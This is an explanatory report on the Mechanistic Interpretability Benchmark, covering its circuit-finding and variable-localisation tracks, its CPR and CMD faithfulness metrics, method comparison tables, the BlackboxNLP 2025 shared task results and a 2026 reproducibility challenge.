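The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. Seven of its 23 authors were at the Technion, including Arad, Haklay, Nikankin and Orgad.

Both tracks use four tasks. Two were already standard, indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John) and sums with numbers of up to two digits. The researchers picked the other two, simple multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and school science questions, because hardly anyone had studied them this way. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus one that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Not every model suits every task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the Mary and John sentences right but only 6% of the colour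 questions.

Every input comes with fixed altered versions for patching, so that two teams can't get different results just by choosing different replacements. The researchers published the training data and one test set but kept a second test set private. Teams upload their circuits or chosen features to a website, which scores them on the private set. For the Mary and John task, the private set contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, so a circuit that works only for familiar names should score badly.

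### Measuring circuits at every size

A circuit's faithfulness *f*, which is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model, depends heavily on how many connections the researcher keeps. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and plot *f* against the share *k* that the circuit keeps. They take two measures from this curve:

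CPR = ∫ *f*(*C_k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C_k*)| d*k*

Here *C_k* is the circuit of size *k*, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *f* is 0.6 for a nearly empty circuit, 1.2 for a circuit with half of the connections and 1 for the whole model. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size. The distances from 1 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and joining them in the same way gives a CMD of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Because *f* is below 1 at small sizes and above 1 at medium ones, the errors cancel in CPR but not in CMD.

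Leaving out unhelpful components can push both *f* and CPR above 1. CPR therefore suits researchers who want to know what helps a model do a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain all its behavior on the task, including its mistakes.

Small circuits have little influence on either score. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the horizontal axis, so they would add just 0.01 to CMD even if they reproduced none of the model's behavior. But the average circuit that Hanna and colleagues found for verb agreement had fewer than 1% of the connections. A random ranking of the connections has a CMD of about 0.75, the same as if circuits reproduced nothing until they included half of the model and then improved linearly.

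The table shows CMD for some of the methods. The last column is for the model with a known circuit and gives the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen | Colour questions, Llama | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
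| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, slope averaged between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, slope averaged between two sets of internal states | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

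The learned mask switches connections off during training and keeps those needed to preserve the model's behaviour. This method and attribution patching did best overall. Hanna and colleagues' method, which averages the slope over the path between two inputs, had the best average on both CMD and CPR.

Patching each connection separately measures the effects that attribution patching estimates, so its weak results are surprising. On the known circuit, it did worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest it did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

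The benchmark's design favours some methods. Circuits found by swapping in values from altered inputs beat those found with average values, which the researchers expected, since the evaluation swaps in the same kind of values. The method with the best average score also comes from Hanna and Belinkov, who helped create the benchmark. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, and it can be partly checked against the known circuit. On that check, the leading method scores slightly below plain attribution patching (0.71 against 0.73), so a circuit can reproduce behaviour well without containing the right connections.

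### Finding a variable inside a state

In the second track, a researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a 1, as people do on paper. The researcher then proposes where in an internal state this carry variable lies.

To test the proposal, the evaluation takes two sums, such as 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and 30 + 47, which does not. Using the second sum's carry in the first would give 32 instead of 42. The evaluation runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces the proposed part of the state with its value from 30 + 47, and checks whether the model answers 32. The score is the share of such pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

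For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in one question, with choices labelled A to D, and second in another, labelled W to Z. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer "B", whereas copying the letter should make it answer "X". A method has to separate the two variables to produce both results.

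The methods differ in what they treat as the parts of a state. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger helped to develop, trains a set of directions to give the predicted answers. The other methods use ready-made parts, either the single numbers in the state (its neurons) or the features of a public sparse autoencoder, and learn only which ones to swap. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The third column of figures uses RAVEL, an existing benchmark by Geva, Geiger and others that tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others.

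| Parts of the state | Answer's position, colour questions | Answer's position, science questions | City's country | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from alignment search | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| The whole state | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

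Alignment search did best, which is expected because it trains its directions on the same kind of test used to score it. The more important result is that sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and in this table they did worse. The comparison covers only variables that a researcher has already named. MIB does not test how well autoencoders find concepts nobody thought of, which people also use them for.

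No method convincingly found the carried 1. Results were at chance in Gemma 2, and there were only faint signs of it in Llama. Mueller and colleagues say the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form these methods can't isolate. The first explanation fits the "bag of heuristics" that Technion researchers found in Llama 3 8B. The track also leaves out every example a model gets wrong, so it can't be used to explain the model's errors.

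### Four teams and ten methods

BlackboxNLP 2025 used MIB for its shared task, an open competition on a common problem. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits.

One team combined several existing methods by averaging their scores, using a fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower one, or both. A second team, from Belinkov's group, improved the step that turns scores into a circuit. They scored the connections on repeated samples of the training data and removed any whose effect changed sign between samples. They also fixed the proportion of helpful connections in advance and used an optimisation program to assemble the circuit. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections.

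| Method | CMD, Mary and John, GPT-2 | CMD, Mary and John, Qwen | CMD, colour questions, Llama | CPR, Mary and John, GPT-2 | CPR, Mary and John, Qwen | CPR, colour questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | not entered | 2.43 | 1.88 | not entered |
| Better selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
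| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not entered | 2.24 | 0.35 | not entered |

On GPT-2's Mary and John task, the best entries reached a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. This was little or no improvement on earlier methods, since attribution patching had scored 0.03 and patching each connection separately had scored 0.02. The path method did as well as any on GPT-2 but failed on Qwen, which illustrates why results from one small model are weak evidence.

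The selection method had the opposite problem on Llama's colour questions. Its CMD of 0.45 was five times that of plain attribution patching, yet its CPR was higher (1.22 against 1.00). Its circuits probably exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer at some sizes, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. The private test for this task has only 50 questions, so the exact figures may be unstable. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

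In the other track, a single team entered two extensions of alignment search that add nonlinear steps to its training. In Llama, the average score for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%, but the score for the carried 1 did not improve (53% against 54%). The organisers are cautious about the gains because recent work suggests that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model does not contain. They compare this to the memorisation problem that control tasks revealed in probes, and call for further checks.

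Only four teams entered the competition, although the workshop received 99 submissions. The team that combined scores and the team in the second track had nine members each and shared eight. Arad and Belinkov, who organised the competition, were also members of the team that improved selection. The entries therefore came from the organisers' own group and two others.

A private test set guards against tuning to the answers, but it can't show that the wider field accepts the tasks and measures. Each team also left out many combinations of model and task. Arad and colleagues say this may be because of limited memory, limited access to hardware or a lack of time before the deadline, but they didn't compare how much computation the methods need. If computing needs are the reason, the leaderboard favours methods that a small university group can run, which may not be the most accurate ones. The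 leaderboard remains open to new entries.

### The reproducibility challenge

The BlackboxNLP organisers added a special track to the ninth edition, set for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, for short papers that repeat published interpretability results. They had in mind the tests on random networks and the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. They wanted authors to add random baselines, report effect sizes and try other models and datasets. They note that such incremental work is hard to publish elsewhere.

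An accompanying challenge, announced by BlackboxNLP (2026), invited participants to re-examine a published paper in one or more of four ways:

| Theme | What participants could do |
|---|---|
| Baselines | Tune the original baselines properly, strengthen trivial ones or add recent competitors |
| Ablation | Remove parts of a method to see which ones produce the gains |
| Generalisability | Try the method on other models, tasks or software |
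| Evaluation | Use other measures, or have people judge whether the method is useful |

The organisers welcomed negative results but said that the aim was to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. They cited the Technion's own work on choosing sparse autoencoder features for steering as an encouraging example. In practice it is hard to do one without the other. Control tasks, for example, enriched probing but also made many earlier probe scores much less convincing.

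They modelled the challenge on the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has run since 2018 and covers all of machine learning. Its latest edition, now an official track of NeurIPS, has 16 accepted papers and takes place in Sydney on 10 December 2026 (MLRC, 2026).

Repeating experiments may soon take much less human work. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments and was tested on reproducing 16 recent papers. Human reviewers rated its reliability at 92.2% for carrying out experiments and 83.3% for designing them, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, a general coding agent. These scores measure how well the system did the work, not how many of the 16 findings held up.

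*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) partly reproduces the evidence for a claim that a language model writing poetry plans a word at the line break. On open models, the same intervention produced a curve of the same shape as the original, but no probe could find the planned word at the line break. The original paper did not report the strength of the intervention or how probable the words were beforehand, so the replicators had to guess both. The smallest model in which the full result holds is still unknown, and finding it would require testing models with more than 2.6 billion parameters.
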